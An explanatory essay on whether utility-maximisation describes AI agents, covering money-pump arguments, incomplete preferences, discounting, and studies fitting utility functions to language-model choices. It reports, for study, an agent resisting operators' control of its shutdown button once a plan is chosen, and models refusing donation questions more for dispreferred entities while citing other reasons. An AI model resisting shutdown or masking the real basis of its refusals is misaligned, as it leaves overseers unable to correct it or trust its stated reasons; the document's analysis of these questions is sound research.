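When outcomes are histories, a utility function can fit any behaviour. For any deterministic policy, a utility function can assign 1 to every history the policy could produce and 0 to every other history. The policy then always gets the maximum utility of 1, so it maximises expected utility. This works just as well for an agent that deletes its own code every ten minutes as for one that does useful work. Using rewards doesn't always avoid the problem. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under a reward of +1 for every action that matches it and −1 for every other action.

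Random sampling makes the construction slightly harder. If the maintenance agent picks A in 70 per cent of runs and B in the rest, its policy could produce either history, so both get a utility of 1. The agent's policy is then optimal, but so is always picking B. We can fix this by adding the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, to the history. Suppose each run draws a whole number from 1 to 100 as its seed, and the agent picks A when the seed is 70 or lower. We assign 1 to A with any seed up to 70, 1 to B with any higher seed, and 0 to everything else. The agent's policy is now the only one that maximises expected utility.

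This function only restates the policy. It implies that the agent wants the bug fixed when the number is 42 and the tests written when the number is 85. The engineer must already know what the agent does with every number to write the function down, and can't use it to predict what the agent would do if the bug became more serious.

We can remove apparent inconsistencies between choices by letting the utility function depend on when each choice is made. If an agent pays to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, its preferences seem cyclical. But if we say that it values B most at the first step, C most at the second and A most at the third, the cycle disappears. The claim that an agent maximises a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour unless we restrict which functions are allowed.

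One way to make a utility function testable is to limit what it can depend on. If an agent chooses between each pair of five jobs, and each job must have a fixed utility with no ties, most of the possible sets of choices don't fit any such function. If utility can depend on the agent's whole history, every set of choices fits some function, so a good fit is evidence about the agent only when the function is limited.

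Another restriction is to require the utility function to be simple. Assigning one then means claiming that a short description of the agent's goals and knowledge explains its behaviour better than an equally short description of its habits. This claim could be false. "Ask before deleting anything" is a short rule, but it takes some effort to express as a utility function over states of a project. An agent that follows many such rules may be easier to describe by its policy.

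The strictest test of a utility function is whether it predicts choices that were not used to construct it. A function that assigns 1 to the histories the agent would produce and 0 to all others predicts that the agent is indifferent between any two histories it would never produce. If the agent's usual choices are unavailable and it must either leave the bug half fixed or delete the project, the function assigns 0 to both options. An agent that reliably leaves the bug half fixed therefore has a preference that the function does not represent.

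### When two runs diverge

An early random draw can affect every later choice in a run. Suppose the maintenance agent begins one run by writing about the affected users and then spends three hours on three different bugs. It begins another run by writing about future failures and then spends three hours on tests. The policy is the same in both runs and each run looks consistent, but the engineer can't tell from this whether the two runs have different utility functions.

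An agent that makes different choices at two times might have the same utility function both times but different information. Suppose it values a bug fix at 1 per affected user and the tests at 40. It thinks the bug is equally likely to affect 10 users or 100, so the fix has an expected value of 55 and the agent picks it. If the agent then reads a log showing that the bug affects only 10 users, the fix is worth only 10, and it switches to the tests.

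Now suppose that the agent reads no log but starts to value each user at 0.3. The expected value of the fix falls to 16.5, and the agent again switches to the tests. An observer would see the same switch in both cases, but the two agents would respond differently to a log showing 100 affected users. The agent that changed its mind after reading a log would go back to the bug fix, which is worth 100 to it, while the agent that now values each user at 0.3 would stay with the tests, because the fix is worth only 30 to it.

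The engineer can also ask the agent at the start what it should do if the log shows 100 users, or if it shows 10. An agent with a fixed utility function gives answers that match what it later does. She should ask in a separate copy of the context, so that the answers can't influence the later choices.

In a language model, a change in information can be hard to distinguish from a change in values. The sentence about affected users may lead the agent to recall relevant facts it would otherwise have overlooked, even though the sentence isn't evidence that more users are affected. To check this, the engineer can give both runs the same full list of considerations. If the runs then make the same choices, the early draw probably affected which facts the agent considered. If they still differ, a change in what the agent values becomes more likely.

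The agents could also choose differently because they have just read different files. An agent that has just read the test files might take 20 minutes to write another test and 40 to fix a bug, while one that has just read the buggy code might take 40 minutes to write the test and 20 to fix the bug. Both could be maximising the same benefit per hour. If so, giving each agent the files that the other has read should remove most of the difference between their choices.

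An agent whose tastes change over time can still make consistent choices, so an observer who sees only the choices could easily take it for one with fixed tastes. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which such an agent's choices maximise a single unchanging utility function. For example, the choices of an agent that always gives extra weight to the current period can fit a single function that discounts more heavily at first than a constant rate would, but less heavily than the agent's own changing tastes do.

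### Discounting and averages across runs

An agent can change its plans just because time has passed, without learning anything or acquiring new tastes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) proved that a person who plans future consumption, gives less weight to more distant pleasures, and is free to reconsider will generally not follow the plan unless they discount the future at a constant rate. With a constant rate, the relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so the person has no reason to change the plan when 1957 arrives. With any other pattern, the relative weights shift as the dates get closer.

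Choices made at different times can conflict when the weight given to an outcome depends on its distance from the present. Strotz gives the example of a glass of champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is his birthday, it matters equally however far away it is. But he may regret his earlier plan if the date matters more as it gets closer.

A person who expects to abandon their plans can bind themselves in advance, which Strotz calls precommitment, or choose the best plan they will actually follow.

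Even if every run discounts at a constant rate, the average of their utility functions may not. Suppose half of the runs multiply the value of a benefit by 0.9 for each step of waiting, the other half multiply it by 0.5, and their utilities are on a common scale. Every run can choose between a benefit of 10 now and a benefit of 13 at the next step.

- The patient runs value the 13 at 11.7, so they wait.
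- The impatient runs value it at 6.5, so they take the 10.

Moving both benefits ten steps into the future multiplies both values by the same number within each run, so no run changes its mind. But the average does:

| Choice | Average value of 10 | Average value of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 13 at step 1 | 10 | 13 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 9.1 |
| 10 at step 10 or 13 at step 11 | 10 × (0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰)/2 = 1.75 | 13 × (0.9¹¹ + 0.5¹¹)/2 = 2.04 |

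The average ranks a benefit of 10 now above 13 at the next step, but ranks 13 at step 11 above 10 at step 10. The impatient runs discount benefits that far ahead almost to nothing, so the patient runs largely determine the second ranking. If the engineer waits until step 10 and averages again, the choice is between 10 now and 13 at the next step, so the average ranks the 10 higher. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's terms, every run satisfies memorylessness but the average doesn't, because ten uneventful steps change how it ranks the same two benefits.

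Jackson and Yariv (2011) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this happens with any weighted sum of utilities when the discount rates differ. More generally, they prove that if a rule for combining the individuals' preferences respects unanimous agreement and is consistent over time, it must follow one individual. In their laboratory experiments, participants chose on behalf of other people with different discount rates. About three quarters of the participants favoured the present in the same way as the average does, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

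The engineer could avoid the reversal by keeping the weights from step 0. Her plan would be consistent, but by step 10 a benefit to a patient run would count about 357 times as much as the same benefit to an impatient one. She would have to explain why patient runs should have so much more influence just because ten steps have passed. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* recommends representing a decision maker's preferences by a sequence of utility functions instead of a single one, which at least shows whether the weights stay fixed or are reset.

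At both step 0 and step 10, half of the runs take the 10 and half wait for the 13, which neither version describes. An engineer who fitted a single discounting agent to the averaged utilities would find a bias towards the present that no individual run has.

### The money-pump argument

Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have used an argument about exploitation to predict how advanced AI will behave. According to this argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. These writers infer that highly capable agents will maximise expected utility, because they won't let themselves be exploited in this way.

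In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) illustrates the first step with an academic who has cyclical preferences over three job offers. The academic starts with a full professorship at $5,000 but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more, so they pay the dean $20 to switch. They then pay another $20 to switch to an associate professorship at $5,500, which they prefer because it has more prestige for slightly less pay. Finally, they pay $20 to return to the full professorship, which leaves them with their original offer and $60 poorer.

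An academic who knew what the dean was planning could see the loss coming and refuse one of the trades. Gustafsson therefore uses a version that also works on an agent that looks ahead. Suppose that the maintenance agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It currently has A as its job for the free hour, and it knows that it will get these offers:

1. It can give up one minute of the hour to settle on A immediately.
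2. If it refuses, it can switch to B.
3. If it refuses again, it can switch to C. If it refuses this too, it keeps A and the full hour.

The agent reasons backwards from the third offer, where it would switch to C because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A with a minute less and B. If the agent's preference for A over B is worth more than a minute, it gives up the minute, even though it could have kept A and the full hour by refusing every offer.

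Gustafsson argues that money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but it isn't certain to lose.

### Incomplete preferences and plans made in advance

Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales both reject the exploitation argument as a way of predicting what AI will do. Thornley objects partly because the theorems people cite don't establish it. The VNM theorem isn't about exploitation. Other well-known results show that an agent can lose money if its beliefs violate the laws of probability, but they put no conditions on its preferences. The argument has to rely on money pumps, which need further assumptions about how agents choose.

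He thinks the completeness assumption fails. Suppose an agent prefers an improved bug fix, A+, to A, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It holds A+ and can swap it for B, then swap B for A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it might make both and end up with A when it could have kept A+. If it decides each swap by tossing a coin, this happens a quarter of the time.

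But the agent need not make both swaps. Thornley suggests a rule under which the agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped A+ for B then refuses to swap B for A. The agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. It avoids the loss while its preferences remain incomplete, so it has no VNM utility function.

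John Wentworth and David Lorell disagree, claiming in *Why Not Subagents* that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". A dominated strategy is one that leaves the agent worse off, by its own standards, than another available strategy. Thornley replies that they consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which an agent has several utility functions and rejects any trade that makes things worse on at least one of them. Such an agent can do badly. Suppose it holds A and could swap it for B, and then swap B for A+, which it prefers to A. One of its utility functions ranks B below A, so it refuses the first swap and never gets A+. An agent that compared complete plans would see that making both swaps is better than making neither. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to support the claim that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated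 strategies.

This is a case of resolute choice, in which an agent picks a plan and sticks to it. Resolute choice also helps agents that violate independence, like the people in Allais's example. Suppose that before choosing, they learn whether their ticket is one of the 66 with a fixed prize. If it isn't, they choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. This choice is the same in both of Allais's pairs, but many people would plan in advance to take the $2,400 in the first pair and the gamble in the second. If only the remaining prizes matter when they choose, they must abandon one of these plans, and they might pay beforehand to be held to it. A resolute agent carries out both plans, so it has no reason to pay.

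Whether resolute choice is a good answer depends on whether options that are no longer available should affect a choice. Gustafsson relies on the principle that they shouldn't, and argues against resolute choice as a way of escaping money pumps. A resolute agent that has turned down A+ refuses to swap B for A, while an identical agent that started with B might accept, even though both have the same options left. The resolute agent's choices therefore depend on its history, which violates memorylessness if the state records only what the agent holds.

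One could defend the refusal by saying that "A after turning down A+" is a different and worse outcome than plain A. Gustafsson considers a similar objection for cyclical preferences. But if we allow enough distinctions like this, every sequence of trades becomes acceptable, as it does with utility functions over histories.

For predicting AI behaviour, whether agents choose resolutely matters more than whether doing so is rational. A language-model agent that can see its earlier choices could follow Thornley's rule, but training might or might not teach it to.

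An agent that evaluates whole plans in advance can also value them in ways that expected utility doesn't allow. It chooses a plan before it learns anything, then carries it out. If it has utilities, they apply to complete plans, as they do for the absent-minded driver.

Such an agent may still behave like an expected-utility maximiser from the outside. Once the agent with a preferential gap has swapped A+ for B, it refuses A every time, as if it preferred B to A. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains why this could matter for the shutdown problem. Before it acts, an agent might have no preference between a plan in which somebody presses its shutdown button and one in which nobody does. Once it has picked a plan, it might work to make sure that the button ends up pressed or unpressed, and stop its operators from changing this. Lack of a preference between the plans would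 then provide little safety. Thornley answers that following a plan can turn a preferential gap into something like a preference, but can't reverse a preference that the agent already has. If the agent already prefers not to spend resources on resisting shutdown, picking a plan shouldn't change that. This answer therefore depends on whether training can produce that preference.

### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

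Bales argues that even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable, capable agents might not bother to remove the weakness. An exploitable agent loses nothing unless somebody knows its preferences, controls the right goods and wants to take advantage. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent against fraud, threats or better-informed traders. Computing the best choice in every situation can be impossibly slow, and the effort might be better spent on learning about the world. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycles as a population of runs with different rankings, yet companies survive in competitive markets.

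Bales concludes that pressure to be competent probably pushes AI towards maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is a real risk, but doesn't guarantee that it does so. Because any behaviour maximises some utility function, this conclusion is useful only if we also know something about the agent's utility function. That knowledge has to come from another source, such as how developers train the agent.

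This seems right for prediction. The money pump shows that an agent with cyclical preferences loses money in certain situations. How much those situations matter to a particular agent is an empirical question.

### Exploiting differences between runs

The maintenance agent's 70 to 30 split between A and B across separate runs does not by itself make it vulnerable to a money pump. If each run has its own project and budget, each run gets the option it prefers and has no reason to pay to switch.

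The situation changes if the runs share resources, because they can waste them reversing each other's choices. Suppose that all the runs work from one list with either job A or job B at the top, and that each run in turn can spend $1 from a common budget to change which job is first. Seventy per cent of runs prefer A enough to pay, and 30 per cent prefer B enough to pay. A run pays whenever it disagrees with the one before it, which happens with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A hundred runs therefore waste about $42 moving the same two jobs up and down. A scheduling system that charges for changes would be enough to cause this, even if nobody planned it.

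Gustafsson's money pumps assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it knows all the offers in advance. Neither is true here, so the $42 isn't evidence that any run violates the VNM axioms. Whoever owns the budget loses the money, just as a company can lose money when two managers with different priorities reverse each other's decisions.

If the runs vary because they are indifferent or have a preferential gap, they won't pay $1 to switch between A and B, so this scheme earns nothing. But a gap can still cause losses across runs. One run might swap A+ for B, and the next might swap B for A. Thornley's rule would prevent the second swap within a single run, but a new run has no record of an earlier one turning down A+. The engineer can protect the project by listing all previously rejected options in every prompt, or by having one run make all the swaps.

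## Fitting one utility function to repeated answers and checking what it predicts

The engineer now wants to assign a utility to each of the maintenance agent's jobs. She pools the agent's answers from separate runs and assumes that each job has one fixed utility, with random error added at every choice. A function fitted on this assumption might predict the agent's answers to more questions of the same kind, its choices in other settings, or which outcomes it will work harder to bring about. Success at one of these predictions is weak evidence of success at another.

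### The standard procedure

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out the best-known procedure and applied it to language models from 2024 or earlier. They report testing 18 open models and five proprietary ones, although their appendix lists 28 open models. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the outcomes. They used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10 per cent.
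2. Ask for choices between pairs. The prompt asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appears in both orders.
3. Repeat the questions. In most experiments they used each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then combined the counts from both orders into one choice frequency.
4. Add more pairs. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would be expensive, so they start with a random selection and fit a first model. They then add pairs whose fitted utilities are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.
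5. Fit Thurstone's model of random error to the choice frequencies.
6. Predict the more common choice in pairs that played no part in the fitting. The share of correct predictions is the held-out accuracy.

The procedure samples every answer independently, so the fitted function describes the population of runs. It provides no evidence that a single run would give consistent answers.

In this version of Thurstone's model, each outcome x has its own mean μ(x) and its own variance σ²(x), and the errors are independent:

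P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The mean is what Mazeika and colleagues report as the outcome's utility.

Giving each option its own variance lets the model fit some preferences that no utility function can represent. In Thornley's ice cream example, he always picks mint choc chip over mint but chooses stochastically between pistachio and either of them. Suppose the means are 0 for mint, 1 for mint choc chip and 0.5 for pistachio, and the variances are 0.01, 0.01 and 100. The model then predicts mint choc chip over mint almost every time, and a split of about 52 to 48 between pistachio and either mint flavour. It fits this preferential gap almost perfectly by treating pistachio as if its utility varied widely between choices, so a good fit is not evidence that the preferences are complete.

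The problem shows up if the pistachio is improved as well. Suppose that Thornley also picks pistachio with chocolate chips over plain pistachio 99 per cent of the time, and that both pistachio flavours have a variance of 100. Their means must then be about 33 apart, so at least one of them is more than 16 away from mint's mean. The model would predict a split of at least 95 to 5 between that flavour and mint, but it was meant to fit even splits.

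### Results for larger models

The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured mainly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Held-out accuracy rose steadily, and the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. It would be 25 per cent if answers were chosen by coin toss.

Larger models also gave more lopsided answers, which the paper interprets as a sign of emerging completeness. This differs from completeness in the VNM theorem, because a model that is exactly indifferent between many outcomes has complete preferences but often splits its answers evenly.

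Held-out accuracy has limits too, because it measures only whether the function predicts the more common answer. If a model picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, a prediction of 99 per cent counts as correct and one of 49 per cent as wrong, although 49 is closer to 73. The held-out pairs also contain outcomes that already have fitted utilities, and a new outcome has none until the model has compared it with others.

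Choices between sure outcomes can't show that the fitted numbers are VNM utilities, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, then compared it with the expected utility of the prizes. Some lotteries had stated probabilities, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. Others didn't, so the model had to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

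The average gap between the two numbers shrank as models became more capable. For lotteries without stated probabilities, the correlation between the gap and MMLU scores was about −0.68. This is better evidence for a VNM utility function than held-out accuracy is, because nothing in the fitting forces the numbers to agree. But this is a trend across models, and any one model may still have a large gap.

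The same kind of question showed how OpenAI's GPT-4o discounts future money. Its choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to 60 months later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve much better than a constant rate. By Strotz's result, an agent that discounts this way, always measuring delay from the present, will tend to abandon its plans. The curve is based on the sums at which the model picks each option half the time. If every run discounted at its own constant rate without error, those sums would follow the run with the middle rate and would fit a constant rate, so a mixture of patient and impatient runs wouldn't explain the curve.

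Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum, without listing the options. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The function therefore predicts some answers in a new format, but those answers are still statements about hypothetical situations.

### Option order and forced answers

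Many models tend to pick the same letter whichever option it stands for. In Mazeika and colleagues' examples of close choices, GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". A critic could say such a model is responding to the layout and has no preference to measure.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by giving the same letter when the options are swapped. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Combining the two orders counts "always A" as a 50-50 split, and across many models, fitted utility functions predicted held-out choices better when the data combined both orders.

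That improvement shows that the letter bias interferes with measuring preferences between outcomes. It doesn't show that the bias reflects indifference, because combining the orders would also help if every model simply had a fixed leaning towards one position.

Buchanan and Foster provide more direct evidence. They offered models two identical portfolios, between which any sensible agent is indifferent, and several models, including Google's Gemma 4 (31B), put almost all their probability on one letter. So an indifferent model may well repeat a letter. Inferring indifference from a repeated letter is weaker, because position bias can also outweigh a slight preference.

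In that case, combining the counts distorts the fitted utilities. Suppose the first position adds 3 to an option's token score, and A's own score is either 1 or 4 higher than B's. The table compares the gap from averaging the two choice frequencies with the gap from averaging their log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)).

| True gap | Picks A when listed first | Picks A when listed second | Gap from averaged frequencies | Gap from averaged log-odds |
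|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73.1% | 1.86 | 4 |

Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds, which removes a constant position bonus exactly. Averaging the frequencies instead still gives the right order, but it makes the larger gap look about nine times as large as the smaller one, when it is four times as large.

A related objection is that forcing a model to choose creates preferences it didn't have. In support of this, Mahajan and colleagues found that stated preferences match later choices better when models may abstain. Mazeika and colleagues reply, as they do about option order, that a model without a preference will alternate or repeat a letter, and the procedure will record an even split.

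But GPT-4o's even split at $3,000 might reflect a preferential gap between the money and the car rather than indifference. The three sums in the example are too far apart to tell which. A smaller improvement, such as an offer of $3,100, would be a better test.

Training a model on divided votes can also produce an even split. In a separate experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, with six citizens for each question. If three citizens vote each way, training pushes the model towards 50 to 50 even though no citizen is indifferent. After training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its open-ended answers named the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent.

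### How temperature sets the scale

Suppose that a model answers with a single token and picks A over B 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1. The same token scores give different splits at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Picks A | Picks B | Fitted Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.5 |

Fitting a utility function to the same model's answers gives utility gaps four times as large at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 2. In Thurstone's model, this difference can appear as larger means or smaller variances at the lower temperature, so the fitting program has to fix the scale by convention.

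Mazeika and colleagues checked two models at several temperatures and found correlations above 0.99 between the fitted means, so the outcomes kept their order and roughly their relative spacing. The scale could still have changed, because doubling every utility at one temperature wouldn't change the correlations.

Measuring the spacing between utilities requires some randomness in the answers, because at temperature 0 a gap of 1 and a gap of 100 produce the same choice.

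When an agent reasons before it answers, temperature also affects the reasoning, so changing it doesn't simply rescale the utility gaps. The engineer would have to measure the maintenance agent's choice frequencies again at each temperature she cares about.

Ratios between utility gaps don't depend on the scale. Mazeika and colleagues used such ratios to calculate exchange rates between groups of people, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve of the form u(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same a, the number of people from the first who are worth one person from the second is:

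N = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

Halving the temperature doubles a and both values of b, which leaves N unchanged.

But the exponential makes exchange rates very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a is 0.2 and the difference in b is 0.46, which gives a rate of 10. If the two outcomes' variances add to 1, the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 68 per cent of the time. If a slightly different wording lowered that to 59 per cent, the difference in b would be 0.23 and the exchange rate would fall to about 3. The question also doesn't specify that choosing one outcome prevents the other, so a model might just judge which event would be better news. Its answers are poor evidence about what it would do if lives depended on its choice.

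### Reading utilities from token probabilities

With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, the engineer can skip the sampling. One pass through the model gives the exact probability of "A" and "B", and the gap between their scores is:

u(A) − u(B) = T·ln(P(A)/P(B))

This gives a gap of 1 at all three temperatures in the table. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open models this way. For five proprietary models, they estimated choice frequencies, usually from about 20 answers to each prompt. If a provider hides the temperature, we can't separate the temperature from the size of the utility gaps using choices alone.

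They then fitted a specific formula for the value of a portfolio with expected return r and standard deviation s, both in per cent:

V = r − β(r² + s²)

The number β measures risk aversion. A second number, κ, converts differences in V into differences between token scores. Because β is a ratio of two fitted slopes, rescaling all the scores changes κ but not β. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011.

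The scale varied much more than that, from a κ of 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B). Suppose both models choose between a portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The fitted numbers imply that both value the riskier portfolio more, but at temperature 1 Gemma should pick it more than 99.9 per cent of the time and Llama about 53 per cent. The difference comes mostly from κ, so it doesn't show that Gemma cares more about money.

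Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on a model whose utility function they had chosen. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new portfolios. Both estimates are close to their targets but miss by more than three standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster report that the targets fall inside the 95 per cent confidence intervals. The method can evidently find a simple utility function that a model has been trained to have. It has not been tested on models that reason at length before answering.

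### Other formats and other personas

A utility function that describes the model, and not just one style of question, should give similar results when the format changes. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked five frontier models about 72 entities that could receive donations. They put all 2,556 pairs to each model five times and turned the answers into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players from their game results. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two orders had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. The models could also rank the entities alphabetically with almost no errors, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so the agreement wasn't a side effect of how they make lists.

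Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, wording and option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found high correlations between the fitted utilities. Placing the questions inside long software-engineering transcripts also made little difference, which is encouraging for the maintenance agent because it works in that kind of context. As with temperature, though, a correlation can miss changes in scale, and exchange rates can change a lot while the order of most outcomes stays the same.

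Personas make a bigger difference. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular American politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. A utility function fitted under the default prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's preferences in another role.

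Probes can help track such changes. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities did. Gilg and colleagues trained probes that tracked preferences even as personas changed them. This suggests that a model can evaluate options in a similar way under different personas while giving those options different values. The engineer would then need a separate utility function for each persona, even if one probe could read all of them. A probe's accuracy shows only that the model's activity contains information about the coming choice. To show that this activity causes the choice, an experimenter would have to change the activity and see whether the choice changes too.

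### Predicting advice, refusals and performance

Slama and colleagues next tested whether preferences measured in one conversation predict behaviour in another. They asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to, and the resulting order had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' own preferences. When they asked the models to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

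These are strong results for predicting choices in another setting, and they matter in practice because users might follow the advice. But the setting isn't very different, since models judge the same entities in both tasks. The pairwise donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

Refusals are less directly related to the original question. Slama and colleagues repeated each donation question up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they preferred less, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The reasons three of the models gave also varied with preference. They called the donation a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals involving the least preferred quarter of entities, and in 96 to 99 per cent of those involving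 the most preferred quarter. An engineer who read only the stated reasons might not notice that preference was involved.

The link was much weaker when the models had a task to do. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no reading questions from the BoolQ test and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no significant relationship. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, preferences predicted the order of results quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

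Slama and colleagues also compared the five most and five least preferred entities on 53 tasks from GAIA, which require tools such as web search, and 16 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench. They found no significant differences for any model, but ran too few trials to rule out small ones. They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences on performance. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that affect judgements but have little influence on effort.

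### Offering preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether fitted utilities guide action. They first repeated the standard fitting procedure with seven models, fitting a separate utility function for each model in each of four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Outcomes in the first three domains described saving a certain number of people or animals, and those in the fourth were policy proposals.

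The functions predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 across the 28 combinations, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000. Some of this accuracy may come from easy comparisons, such as saving more people rather than fewer from the same country. But they can't explain all of it, because mean accuracy was still 0.921 for policies, which didn't come with numbers of lives.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese to English. Each task was part of a competition, and the prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two pieces in both orders, without seeing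 the incentive, and judged which was better.

If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the models should have produced better work for the outcomes they preferred. Across 8,400 comparisons, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time when ties were excluded, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

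Other changes to the prompt had larger effects:

| Comparison | Share won by the work named first | Combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" role | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | not applicable |

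The effort result shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect the improvement. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the quality of a model's work can depend on what the sponsor will fund. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the drop in quality may reflect that training rather than the fitted utilities.

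The models did no better work with a preferred outcome at stake than in the same competition with no stated outcome, even when the preferred outcome was saving 1,000 people. They also needed an instruction to try harder. These results answer the possible objection that equal quality is compatible with maximising expected utility if effort has no disutility for a model. Such a model should do its best for any outcome with positive utility, even if another has much more. But it should also do better with a preferred outcome at stake than with none, and it shouldn't need to be told to try harder.

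Larger utility gaps didn't produce larger differences in quality either. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to incentives that were too small or to the models not taking them into account.

The experiment can't exclude a small effect. Each combination of model and task had at most 300 comparisons, and after correcting for testing 28 combinations, only a win rate of about 59 per cent or more would have counted as a clear improvement. The overall average is more informative, and its confidence interval makes an average effect of more than about four percentage points unlikely. This result is compatible with the tiny differences that Slama and colleagues found on BoolQ. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models. The models tested may not have believed the sponsor was real, and a model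 might respond to incentives in a longer task where its work determines the outcome.

They conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other contexts. This seems right for the models and tasks they tested. The preferences could still be harmful, since Slama and colleagues found that preferences like these predict advice and refusals, and a model that never works harder for a preferred outcome can still recommend it to thousands of users.

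### Testing the maintenance agent

The engineer can fit the function to the jobs the maintenance agent actually does in its free hour, so she doesn't have to assume that its statements match its behaviour. She can leave some pairs of jobs out of the fit and check whether the function predicts how often the agent chooses each job in those pairs, not only which one it chooses more often.

To test the utility function in another setting, she could use it to predict which job the agent recommends to a colleague, or which it does first when it has time for both. She should write the predictions down before looking at the results, and check whether they are more accurate than those of a simple rule such as "pick the first job on the list", because otherwise the utility function has added nothing.

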